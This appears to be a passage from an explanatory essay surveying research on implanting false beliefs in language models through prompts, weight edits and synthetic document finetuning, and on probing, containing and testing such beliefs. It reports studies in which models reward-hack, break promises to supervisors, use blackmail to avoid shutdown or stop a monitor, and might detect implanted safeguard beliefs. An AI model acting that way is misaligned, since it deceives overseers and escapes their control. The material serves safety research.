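This remedy may also require deliberately giving the agent a false belief, since the true risk of detection could be well below the minimum. In the simplest case, the agent would protect that belief as the robot protects its warning about the corridor. If it believes that people catch 90 per cent of deceptions, it expects deception to be worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 = −80, so it would not try deception or approve a successor that thought the risk was low.

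An agent with a separate risk assessor might stop trusting it. The agent's planner could read reports of other systems that deceived people without getting caught, and notice that the assessor never gives a low risk estimate, whatever the evidence. The planner would then have the same reason to distrust the assessor that the robot had to distrust the guard on its arithmetic.

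## Implanting false beliefs in language models

Xu and colleagues proposed designing what an AI system can believe, but they did not build such a system. Other researchers have tried to implant single beliefs in language models. For example, they take a model that has learned that cakes bake at about 350°F (177°C), try to make it believe that the right temperature is 450°F (232°C), and test whether the new belief lasts.

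Stewart Slocum and colleagues ran a large set of such tests for *Believe It or Not*. They measured belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. A model that deeply believes a claim uses it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it represents knowledge from its original training. They tried implanting claims by stating them in a prompt, editing them into the model's weights, and training the model on made-up documents.

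### Prompts and edits

A prompt is the easiest way to give a model a false claim. Slocum and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim, and used the one that worked best. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps whatever it learned about cakes in training.

Editing changes the weights, but only in a small part of the network. Suppose an editor wants a model to say that the capital of France is Rome. When the model reads "the capital of France", one of its layers receives a list of numbers, *k*, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights, *W*. The result, *v*, helps the model to produce "Paris". In outline, the editor does the following:

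1. Find the layer that contributes most to the answer.
2. Record *k*, and work out the result *v*′ that would lead the model to "Rome".
3. Add a change *D* to the matrix so that (*W* + *D*)*k* = *v*′.

AlphaEdit, the editing method in these tests, also requires *D* to have no effect on the numbers the layer receives from a large sample of other text. This keeps the edit from disturbing the rest of the model's knowledge.

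The edit may also fail to change related answers that should follow from it. If Rome were the capital of France, the French president would probably work there. But a question about the president's office can produce different numbers in the layer that the edit doesn't change, so the model still answers "Paris". In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing methods also update related facts and found that they often don't.

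Slocum and colleagues had similar trouble. Their false claims were short stories, so they had to split them into single sentences before editing. A sentence that said only that an amendment had passed by 52 per cent to 48 had too little context for the model to connect it with a particular vote, while a sentence with the full background made the recorded numbers noisy. Edited models often learned one part of a story without the rest. Adding more rewordings of each sentence didn't reliably help.

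### Training on made-up documents

Synthetic document finetuning changes the weights through ordinary training. Rowan Wang and colleagues described a version of it in April 2025, and Slocum and colleagues built on theirs:

1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, and then think of particular documents of each kind.
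3. Have it write 40,000 of these documents and revise each one.
4. Mix them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model on the whole collection.

The model's task in training is to predict each piece of text, *x*ₜ, from the text before it. Its penalty for a document is

−Σₜ ln *P*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

If the model gives "450" a probability of 1 per cent at the point where a recipe states the temperature, the loss for that word is 4.6. At 90 per cent, the loss is only 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss.

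This formula doesn't depend on whether the text is true. A model could lower its penalty by learning that cakes bake at 450°F, or by learning only that a certain kind of document says so. The variety of the documents seems to affect which of these it learns. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of a single description, models did about as well on direct questions about the claim but used it much less when reasoning about related matters.

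A typical document is about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so 40,000 documents contain about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. Models usually began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The least plausible claims needed the most, such as the claim that programmers widely use a comment reading "ignore below" to make reviewers skip code. Belief in this claim was 80 per cent when the researchers used 40,000 different documents, but 50 per cent when they repeated 2,000 documents for the same amount of training.

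Models trained only on the false documents tend to mention the claim where it doesn't belong. For example, a model taught a false story about an ALS drug may bring up that drug when asked how regulators assess treatments for other rare diseases. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduces this, and so does putting a marker at the start of each false document. Training doesn't penalise the model for failing to predict the marker, so the model learns to raise the claim after seeing the marker and not to bring it up otherwise. Researchers who want a model to act on a claim sometimes leave out both measures, because a model can recall a claim when asked and still fail to use it in a task.

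### Twenty-four claims

For most tests, Slocum and colleagues implanted one claim at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. They grouped the claims by plausibility. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its original training data end.

| Class | Number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
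| Events before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Events after the cutoff | 5 | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's president failed |

The cake claim is in the egregious class and includes other bad advice, such as using frozen butter and adding vinegar to the batter.

A high score on false claims about events after the model's training cutoff doesn't show that further training can override a model's existing beliefs. Nothing in the original training contradicts these claims, and they were often plausible to the model before being implanted. The researchers had chosen surprising events, so a version in which the event didn't happen seemed more likely than the truth. The published list of false claims also includes a real event, the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025.

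### Using the claim

An ordinary belief affects what someone thinks about other things. In an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a model that learns of a new planet discovered in 2025 might also become more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. Slocum and colleagues looked for effects like this with three kinds of request:

- a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven;
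- a question about a consequence, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs;
- a rough estimate, such as how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens run.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers excluded ambiguous answers from the scores. If 30 answers out of 100 fitted the false claim, 10 fitted the truth and 60 were ambiguous, the score would be 30 out of 40, or 75 per cent.

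Models trained on the documents generally used the claims, though less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. The model trained on the cake claim assumed ovens at 450°F in its estimate. The gravity claim even affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The training documents were all in English, but models gave the false answers just as readily in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

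Edited models mostly failed these tests, while prompted models did well even though their weights still encoded the true facts. Using a claim in a task therefore doesn't show that a model believes it, because the model may only be acting as if the claim were true.

### Defending the claim

The difference between prompted models and models trained on documents was clearer when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been trained on something false and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. Prompted models often went back to the true answer, while trained models changed their answers only slightly. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the false claim over four turns of conversation. Prompted models often gave in, but trained models mostly kept defending the claim, often with details from the made-up documents.

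The researchers also asked models to find what was false in a text that agreed with the implanted claim. One model held the implanted belief that Kansas voters passed an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when in fact 59 per cent voted against it. The researchers told this model that the text came from a model with false beliefs. In reply, it made a confused remark about a six-week abortion ban and then repeated that the amendment had passed.

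A trained model might keep pretending through all of this, so the researchers described situations in which the false answer would cause real harm. In these situations, a model they had told to pretend gave the false answer much less often than a trained model did, at least for subtle claims and events before the cutoff. This suggests that the trained models weren't simply pretending.

Implanting egregiously false claims worked less well. The model trained on the inverse-cube law uses it to solve physics problems, but it can identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that states it.

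The model has plenty of other knowledge that conflicts with an inverse-cube law of gravity. A planet's year grows as its distance from the Sun to the power of 1.5 under the true inverse-square law, but would grow as the distance squared under the false one. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last 5.2^1.5, or about 11.9 Earth years, by the true law and 5.2², or about 27, by the false one. A model that has learned the length of Jupiter's year can refute the false law with this short calculation. The made-up documents could explain away that conflict, but there are similar conflicts for every other planet and moon.

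It is hard to say whether this model believes the law. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that language models have a collection of tendencies that resemble beliefs, rather than crisp beliefs that anyone can easily check. That fits the gravity model, which has one tendency when it solves problems and another when it reviews a text. David Lewis's beliefs about the streets of Princeton were similarly compartmentalized.

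### Thinking for longer

A capable reasoner might find its own mistakes if it had more time. Slocum and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, using six claims, including the one about cakes but not the one about gravity. They asked the model to think in up to 30 steps, or as if it had anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also gave it increasingly demanding instructions for analysis, or forced it to use a set number of tokens. In every version, they told it to look for contradictions with other things it knew.

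No method consistently weakened the implanted beliefs. In one run of nearly 1,000 tokens, the model noted that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. It switched between the true and false answers partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of runs. These switches were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

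This doesn't prove that the cake claim is sturdier than the gravity claim, because the two results come from different tests. It also provides little evidence about an agent that could reflect for days, because the model only repeated itself beyond 1,200 tokens. The researchers suggest that current training doesn't reward models for criticising their deeply held beliefs. If so, the claims may have survived because Qwen3-32B isn't good at this kind of criticism, and a model trained to examine its own beliefs might be better at it.

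### Ordinary and adversarial probes

A model's answers may not show everything it has learned, so Slocum and colleagues also looked at its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. It calculates *w*·*h* + *b*, a weighted sum of a statement's activations *h* plus a constant, and classes the statement as true if the result is positive.

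For an ordinary probe, the researchers chose the weights *w* using 200 true and false statements about unrelated subjects. Each statement placed something in a category, for example by calling a Colombian airline a company (true) or a plant (false). They then applied the probe to the implanted claim and the fact it replaced, and counted the implant as a success only if the probe classified the claim as true and the fact as false. Models trained on documents passed this test for most claims apart from the most egregious.

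Prompted models also passed ordinary probes for most claims but often dropped those claims under pressure, so passing such a probe is weak evidence of a lasting belief.

An adversarial probe tests for any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. A hypothetical network has only two activations. The first records whether a statement looks true, and the second is active only for implanted falsehoods.

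| Statement | Activations | Ordinary probe, *w* = (1, 0) | Adversarial probe, *w* = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary falsehood | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Implanted truth | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Implanted falsehood | (1, 1) | 1 | −1 |

The ordinary probe does not use the second activation because its training examples contain no implanted claims. The adversarial probe's training examples include some implanted falsehoods labelled as false, so the probe learns to use that activation and can then detect other implanted falsehoods.

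To build such a probe, the researchers implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They also used 20 subjects on which they had done no extra training. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. They included the implanted truths so that the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting which subjects had appeared in synthetic documents.

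The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, including all the subtle ones. They missed all the false events after the cutoff and three of the five before it. For the claims the probes missed, the researchers found no weighted sum of the activations that separated the falsehood from real knowledge and also worked on new subjects. When the researchers left out the implanted truths, the probes could also use signs of synthetic training. They then detected more of the false events before the cutoff but still missed some.

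The online summary of *Believe It or Not* says that a probe's success suggests the model in some sense knows what is true. The full paper is more cautious, because a probe might detect something other than disbelief. One adversarial probe responded to features linked to falsehoods, but also to some linked to hypothetical scenarios and to whether something seemed normal or surprising. The made-up documents used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web pages. Asking a trained model whether it had any surprising beliefs was also an effective way to get it to reveal the implanted claim.

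The adversarial result therefore shows that most implanted falsehoods leave a trace, but not that the model disbelieves them. It also comes from a much smaller model than the main one, taught 40 claims at once without the ordinary web pages. Still, if a probe can find such a trace, a sufficiently capable model might learn to use it too, and begin to doubt any belief that has it.

### Documents marked as false

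An ideal agent learns nothing about a claim from a document it knows is fabricated, if the document was equally likely to exist whether the claim is true or false. Language models in training do not behave like this. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every made-up document, saying that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. These notices weakened models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in the others, even though the models easily recognised the documents as untrustworthy when asked.

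Replacing the invented experts named in the documents with famous ones, or removing the experts altogether, also made little difference. Making the documents agree with one another and state the claim directly helped more. When the researchers first trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a published description of synthetic document finetuning, the technique still implanted the false claims just as well.

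The strongest protection was to train the model on conversations in which its instructions said that the claim was false but that it should answer as if the claim were true. Once the researchers removed those instructions, the model no longer gave the false answer. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role, but not how it usually answers. Putting the same request at the top of a document, instead of in a conversation, didn't fully prevent the model from adopting the claim.

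The model's prior beliefs mattered more than the notices. On most tests, the probability that the untrained model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the variation in how well training implanted the claims. Training thus resembles Bayesian updating in that improbable claims are harder to implant, but it doesn't discount an unreliable source as Bayesian updating would.

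Training can also implant a belief that an ideal agent would reject, because training changes the weights without requiring the model's approval. Afterwards, the model evaluates the claim using the beliefs that training gave it.

### Leaving a gap

A developer who doesn't want a system to know about a subject can also remove it from the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out documents about biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The models kept their unrelated abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about such threats. But they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

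An implanted falsehood has a similar weakness. When Slocum and colleagues gave their trained models a simulated web search that returned a full and accurate account, belief in the implanted claims fell substantially. This worked better than arguing with the models or pointing out contradictions. However, when the search returned the false account to a model with no implanted claim, that model moved towards the falsehood by a comparable amount. The models may have accepted what the search returned without assessing which account was better supported. Either way, a developer would have to keep detailed contrary evidence away from the system to preserve an implanted belief.

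A model with a gap in its knowledge may notice that it doesn't know a recipe and look it up, while a model with a false recipe has no obvious reason to look. A gap doesn't conflict with anything else the model knows, though, so reflection can't refute it. But a gap can't make an agent avoid anything. If the warehouse robot had no information about the north corridor, it would probably treat it like any other corridor and drive in. To keep the robot out, the engineers would need to implant a false belief, add a rule or lock a door.

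### Whether a false belief can be contained

Yudkowsky expected a planted falsehood such as 222 + 222 = 555 to break down when the system reasoned about unfamiliar problems. The experiments suggest that some falsehoods don't. Claims about a vote or a golfer's career, on which few other facts depend, survived argument and several kinds of scrutiny, and an adversarial probe could not distinguish some of them from real knowledge.

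Of the 24 claims, the closest to Yudkowsky's sum is that arithmetic varies from place to place, so that 2 + 2 doesn't always make 4. Slocum and colleagues class it as egregious, along with the inverse-cube law, and the egregious claims held up worst under criticism. When the researchers showed models the complete true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely, neither prompting nor training produced strong belief in the egregious claims. Yudkowsky's argument therefore fits best for the kind of falsehood he was addressing, one that conflicts with a great deal of other knowledge.

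More capable models might be better at finding conflicts, but size alone didn't help in these experiments. Across models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger ones believed the implanted claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. Implanting also worked very well in GPT-4.1, the most capable model the researchers tried. All of these tests examined models with fixed weights, so they don't show whether the belief would survive later training, which researchers studied in 2026, or whether the model would choose to pass it on to a successor.

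Containment can also mean keeping a falsehood from affecting other beliefs. The experiments suggest this is difficult, because the training that makes a model use a claim in new situations also makes it draw conclusions from the claim, as when the gravity model revised its estimates about distant planets. This could be a serious problem if the false belief is meant as a safeguard. Suppose engineers trained a language model to believe that the north corridor is unsafe, thoroughly enough that it planned every route around the corridor. If the model then read that the same crew had laid every floor in the building, it might start avoiding the other corridors too.

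## Checking that a belief is held, contained and stable

Engineers who train a language model to believe falsely that the north corridor is unsafe need to check three things. The first is that the model uses the belief and doesn't merely state it, since it might call the corridor unsafe and still send the robot through. The second is that the error stays within its domain, since the model might keep the robot out of the corridor but also start treating sound floors elsewhere as unsafe. The third is that both remain true as the model goes on learning, since it might behave as they want only until its next round of training.

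### Why a good record elsewhere doesn't help

Suppose one model treats only the north corridor as unreliable, while another treats every corridor the robot has seldom used that way. Both plan trips along the busy west aisle equally well, so successful trips there can't show the engineers which model they have, just as the robot learned nothing about the north corridor from its usual route. The engineers could find out with a single order that has to go through the quiet east corridor, because a robot using the second model would refuse it.

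The theorems that recover an agent's world model from its choices have the same limit, because they constrain only the parts of the model that the tested goals depend on. The engineers have to test the agent with goals that depend on the domain of the error, and on any domains it might spread to, to learn what the agent believes about them.

### Whether the model acts on the belief

A model that answers 555 when asked but plans with 444 would pass any test made up only of questions. A better test is to give two copies of a model opposite beliefs and see whether they act differently. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this method to measure how far models act on their beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.

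The experiment used checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task where it had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

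| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later checkpoint clearly used what it had learned. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the model may not have learned the claim, or may have learned it but given it little weight.

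Training two copies also separates the effect of a claim from the effect of its topic. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its original rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. With only one copy, they might have attributed the drop to the claim about the grader.

Actions can also reveal a belief that is missing from a model's stated reasoning. In another set of tests, two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took final actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

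In the warehouse, the engineers could teach one copy of the robot's model that the north corridor is unsafe and another that it is safe, then compare the routes they plan. If both copies avoid the corridor, something other than the belief is keeping the robot out, such as a habit learned from old delivery logs. If only the first copy avoids it, the training has changed what the model does. The engineers still wouldn't know whether that copy believes the claim or only acts as if it were true.

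### A model that accepts any fact in a tag

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger trained a single model to believe whatever appears inside a "facts" tag in its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and wrote documents that treated each one as true. In training, each document followed a tag containing its fact, and the model learned to predict the document but not the tag.

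They then put claims the model had never seen into the tag. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. In one of the tests, the model had to plan a trip to Canada's capital with its climate and altitude in mind. A response counted towards the belief rate only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in its written reasoning.

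On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, had a belief rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts, then by about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in facts, reaching 0.86 after 10,000. The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably raised the rates after training. On false claims from two public collections, the rate was lower, at about 0.16 after 100 facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

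The belief was weaker when someone challenged it. When the researchers told the model twice that reliable sources said the opposite, it kept to the false fact in 47 per cent of conversations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the original model. On questions that presupposed the truth, models trained on a single false fact by ordinary SDF kept to it more often, for every kind of fact.

Sutradhar and Roger also tried to use the tag in a safety test, with a related model of 27 billion weights. An email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and it has the means to blackmail him. A fact in the tag said that the scenario was a real deployment. The model resorted to blackmail in 8 of 120 runs with this fact and 13 of 120 without it, which is not a clear difference. But the model rarely suspected a test even without the fact, so believing it would have made little difference,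 and the similar results don't show that the model failed to believe it.

### Looking for doubt inside the model

A model might follow a tagged fact while internally representing it as false. To look for this, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a method from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The lens turns activations from the middle of a network into a list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

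As a language model reads, each layer updates a list of numbers at every position in the text. At the last layer, a fixed matrix *W* turns that list into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. The lens estimates what an earlier list, *h*, contributes to those scores:

1. Work out how a small change in *h* would change the final list, both at that position and at later ones. The table of these rates of change is a Jacobian matrix.
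2. Average the matrix over many positions and texts to get *J*, with a separate *J* for each layer.
3. Multiply *h* by *J*, rescale the result as the model normally would, and apply *W*.
4. Rank the words by score.

Averaging across texts reduces effects peculiar to one text. For example, if a small rise in one activation raises the score for "false" by three times the size of that rise in one text and by an equal amount in another, the average effect is twice the rise.

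Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. A score of 0.5 means one such word in every two lists. They took these readings at the end of the tag, just after the model had read the fact.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained by SDF on one false fact | The same false fact | 0.006 |
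| Trained by SDF on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The model trained on the tag showed almost no sign of doubt, but training might have changed its activations so that a lens fitted to the original model could no longer read them. To check, the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model. The gap between true and false facts in the tag was still no more than 0.004.

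Other results make the low score harder to interpret. When the researchers put false statements in the prompt without a tag, the original model scored 1.74 but the trained ones scored only 0.31 to 0.34. So training had reduced signs of doubt even where the model was supposed to stay sceptical. The score also did not predict which tagged facts the model would defend when challenged. The correlation was 0.03, whereas a useful measure of doubt would give a clearly negative one.

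Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. They averaged over 1,000 texts to build theirs, while Sutradhar and Roger used 24. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token. A low score is therefore evidence against the kind of doubt that inclines a model to say "false", but the model could represent its disbelief in some other way.

### Rewarding the measure

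The model trained on the tag sometimes referred to the false fact as something it had been given, with remarks such as "the provided facts state that". To stop this, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning. A response received a reward of 1 if it acted on the false fact and never named the tag or the prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. Another language model graded the whole response, including the reasoning. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched that of ordinary SDF.

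But the reward was almost the same as the measured belief rate. Suppose a model follows the tag in 100 answers. In 40 it believes the fact, and in the other 60 it treats the fact as an instruction and says so. The measured belief rate is 40 per cent. If training teaches the model to stop mentioning the tag in those 60 answers, the measured rate rises to 100 per cent, although the model's beliefs haven't changed. Before training, every answer that didn't mention the tag came from belief, but afterwards only 40 per cent do.

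In one failed run, the model cut its reasoning to almost nothing on every response and reached a belief rate of 1.0. An earlier version of the reward gave some credit to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. The model then acted on the facts 95 per cent of the time, but it cited the prompt in 78 to 93 per cent of its answers to direct questions.

Tests that were not used in the reward are better evidence. After the reinforcement learning, the model stuck to false facts through two rebuttals in 55 per cent of conversations, up from 47 per cent. It did slightly worse than before on questions that assumed the truth. The belief may have become a little firmer, but by much less than the belief rate suggests. Sutradhar and Roger warn that the training makes their main measure harder to trust.

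### Whether the error stays in its domain

The simplest way to check a belief that is meant to depend on a tag is to remove the tag. Sutradhar and Roger compared three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. With the tag present, all three produced the same level of belief after 64 steps. Without it, the model still believed the false facts at the two higher rates but not at the lowest, a difference that the tests with the tag could not have shown. They also had to mix in ordinary questions with an empty tag, an irrelevant tag or no tag, because models trained only on the documents used the false facts in answers where they didn't belong.

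An error can also spread much further from its subject. The researchers took 25 models, each trained by ordinary SDF on one false fact, and asked them whether various unrelated things were real. For each thing, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the next word being "real" or "fictional":

*p* = *P*(real)/[*P*(real) + *P*(fictional)].

The test used 24 real things and 24 invented ones of matching kinds, such as the mineral olivine and the made-up mineral orrenite. The separation is the average *p* for the real things minus the average for the invented ones, and it is 1 for a model that tells them apart perfectly.

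| Model | Average *p*, real things | Average *p*, invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary SDF, one fact per model | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Although each model had learned only one false fact, the models had become much more willing to accept invented things as real. They hadn't begun to doubt real things. Their scores on standard tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic barely changed, so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the damage.

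In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) call this damage reality drift. They trained models on documents describing invented companies and products and an AI system with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. After this training, the probability that one model, Qwen3-14B, assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent.

Linear probes on the same models also rated real and made-up things as more alike after the training, but for a different reason. For Qwen3-14B, most of the change came from the probes rating real things as less real. The results of both methods therefore indicate that the training did damage beyond its subject, but they differ on what the damage was.

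Nutter and colleagues think SDF interferes with the training that turned a text predictor into a coherent assistant. Their remedy, called grafting, is to train the base model, the version from before that training, on the documents. They then add the resulting change in weights, *Δ*, to the weights of the finished assistant. In Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B, this avoided most of the drift on made-up things.

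In Llama, though, grafting also weakened the intended behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 100, the original model scored 27 for this behaviour, the ordinary SDF model 75 and the grafted model 43. A method can therefore seem to contain a belief better partly because it has implanted the belief more weakly, which is a reason to measure containment and use of the belief together.

### Traces on unrelated text

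Training on a narrow subject can also affect how a model processes unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models on 10,000 ordinary texts before and after such training. They compared middle-layer activations over the first five tokens and averaged the differences. They translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the trained model's activations to see what the model would write.

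The results indicated what the training data was about. When the researchers did this to a model trained on false facts about cakes and gave it an unrelated writing prompt, it began to write about cake-baking methods. They then gave an AI agent these results and let it ask the original and trained models up to five questions. It identified the broad subject of the training for 91 per cent of 33 models. An agent without the results did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions.

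Removing the average difference made the models worse at predicting the training documents. It also made two of the three models tested this way better at predicting ordinary text. This suggests overfitting, in which a model learns something that helps on its training data but hurts elsewhere. Every document was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its training error by favouring that subject all the time.

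Mixing in ordinary text largely removed the traces. When half the text was ordinary, the agent no longer reliably identified the subject. But in the smallest Llama model tested, the ordinary text also weakened the false belief.

A trace shows that engineers can't assume a change is confined to the model's answers about one subject, although the trace is not itself a false belief about anything else. It might also help a system find its own implanted beliefs, if the system could compare its activations with those of an earlier version. Models with implanted beliefs are therefore imperfect stand-ins for a system that picked up a false belief in ordinary training, since broad training of the kind that produces chat models left little or no trace.

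### Whether the belief lasts through further training

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) asked what an implanted belief does when training continues. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this sometimes start to misbehave much more widely, for example by deceiving users. This is called emergent misalignment.

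Telling the model in the training prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable can prevent that spread. The model still learns to exploit them but doesn't become misaligned in other ways. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a model that already believed exploiting them was acceptable would need the instruction.

They generated about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on a mix of these and ordinary text. The model passed the belief tests. It described reward hacking favourably, applied the idea to related tasks, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating less harshly. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model could earn rewards by ending the program before the tests ran or by copying the expected answers into its code.

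The belief gave no protection. On an overall misalignment score from 0 to 1, the four runs that started from the trained model ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five that started from the original model ended between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to choose four runs out of nine, so if the documents had made no difference, the chance of the four highest scores all falling in the first group would be 1 in 126. The instruction in the prompt did prevent the spread.

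Part of the difference existed before the reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had made the model much more willing to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced. Leaving out the blackmail test gives a fairer comparison of what happened during the reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to reward-hack | Increase |
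|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

By this measure, learning to cheat did about four times as much damage to the model that had learned to approve of cheating.

Jose and Stastny also ran a positive control, a test in which they expected the documents to work. They wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that models which reward-hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Teaching the original model to reward-hack barely changed its moral reasoning, but a model trained on the documents argued from consequences much more often after it learned to reward-hack. SDF can therefore shape what a model learns later, at least in this case.

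They explain the two results by distinguishing adding an association from overriding one. Nothing in the model's earlier training linked cheating on tests with a particular moral theory, so the documents could add that link. But the link between cheating and bad intentions was probably already strong. The documents changed what the model said about cheating but didn't break that link, and may have strengthened it. That is plausible, since an article defending reward hacking as good behaviour repeatedly mentions it alongside misalignment.

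Jose and Stastny acknowledge that the distinction is rough, because the first set of documents also added a link between cheating and helpfulness. They tested one model in one training environment, and a larger or better-designed collection of documents might have a stronger effect. Even so, their result is strong evidence that a developer can't predict how a model will respond to its next round of training from the fact that it passes the usual belief tests. For the warehouse, the result suggests that a warning about a corridor the model has never heard of is more likely to last than one that contradicts its building records.

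### Training on documents about good behaviour

An implanted disposition can also fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well and another on 230,000 about systems that behave badly. They trained a third copy on neither set. All three then received further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

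On multiple-choice questions that closely resembled the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good examples scoring highest. In more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents usually scored about the same. On one test of concern for people's long-term interests, the copy trained on bad examples did better. When the copies worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

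In the conversation tests, both copies trained on documents behaved as well as or better than the copy trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that training on text about AI alignment may have mattered more than which behaviour the documents described. As with the promises about honesty, only a comparison between opposite sets of documents could show this. The documents were mostly fictional scenarios and research write-ups about AI systems, so the experiment is weaker evidence about factual claims, such as one about a floor.

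To check that a factual belief lasts, engineers would have to repeat the tests of use and containment after each kind of training the model is likely to receive. People chose the training in all these experiments, so the results concern stability under further training and don't show whether the belief would last if the model chose the training itself. To test that, engineers could let the model pick its successor's training documents from a set that includes corrections of the false belief, and then check what the successor believes.

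### How large the tested models were

| Work | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | 1 billion to 32 billion weights |
| Sutradhar and Roger | 7 billion to 27 billion, with most results at 8 billion |
| Jose and Stastny | 70 billion |
| Nutter and colleagues | 14 billion, 70 billion and 284 billion |
| OpenAI | About the size of o4-mini |
| Højmark and colleagues | o3 checkpoints and gpt-oss-120b |

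The o3 checkpoints come closest to a frontier model, although o3 dates from 2025 and stronger models have since replaced it. They are evidence that implanted beliefs can guide such a model's actions, but not that the beliefs stay contained or last. The largest test of containment used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. Ordinary SDF damaged its sense of what is real and made its preferences less consistent, and grafting reduced both problems. That result comes from one training run with one implanted behaviour. None of these studies tested the strongest models of autumn 2026.

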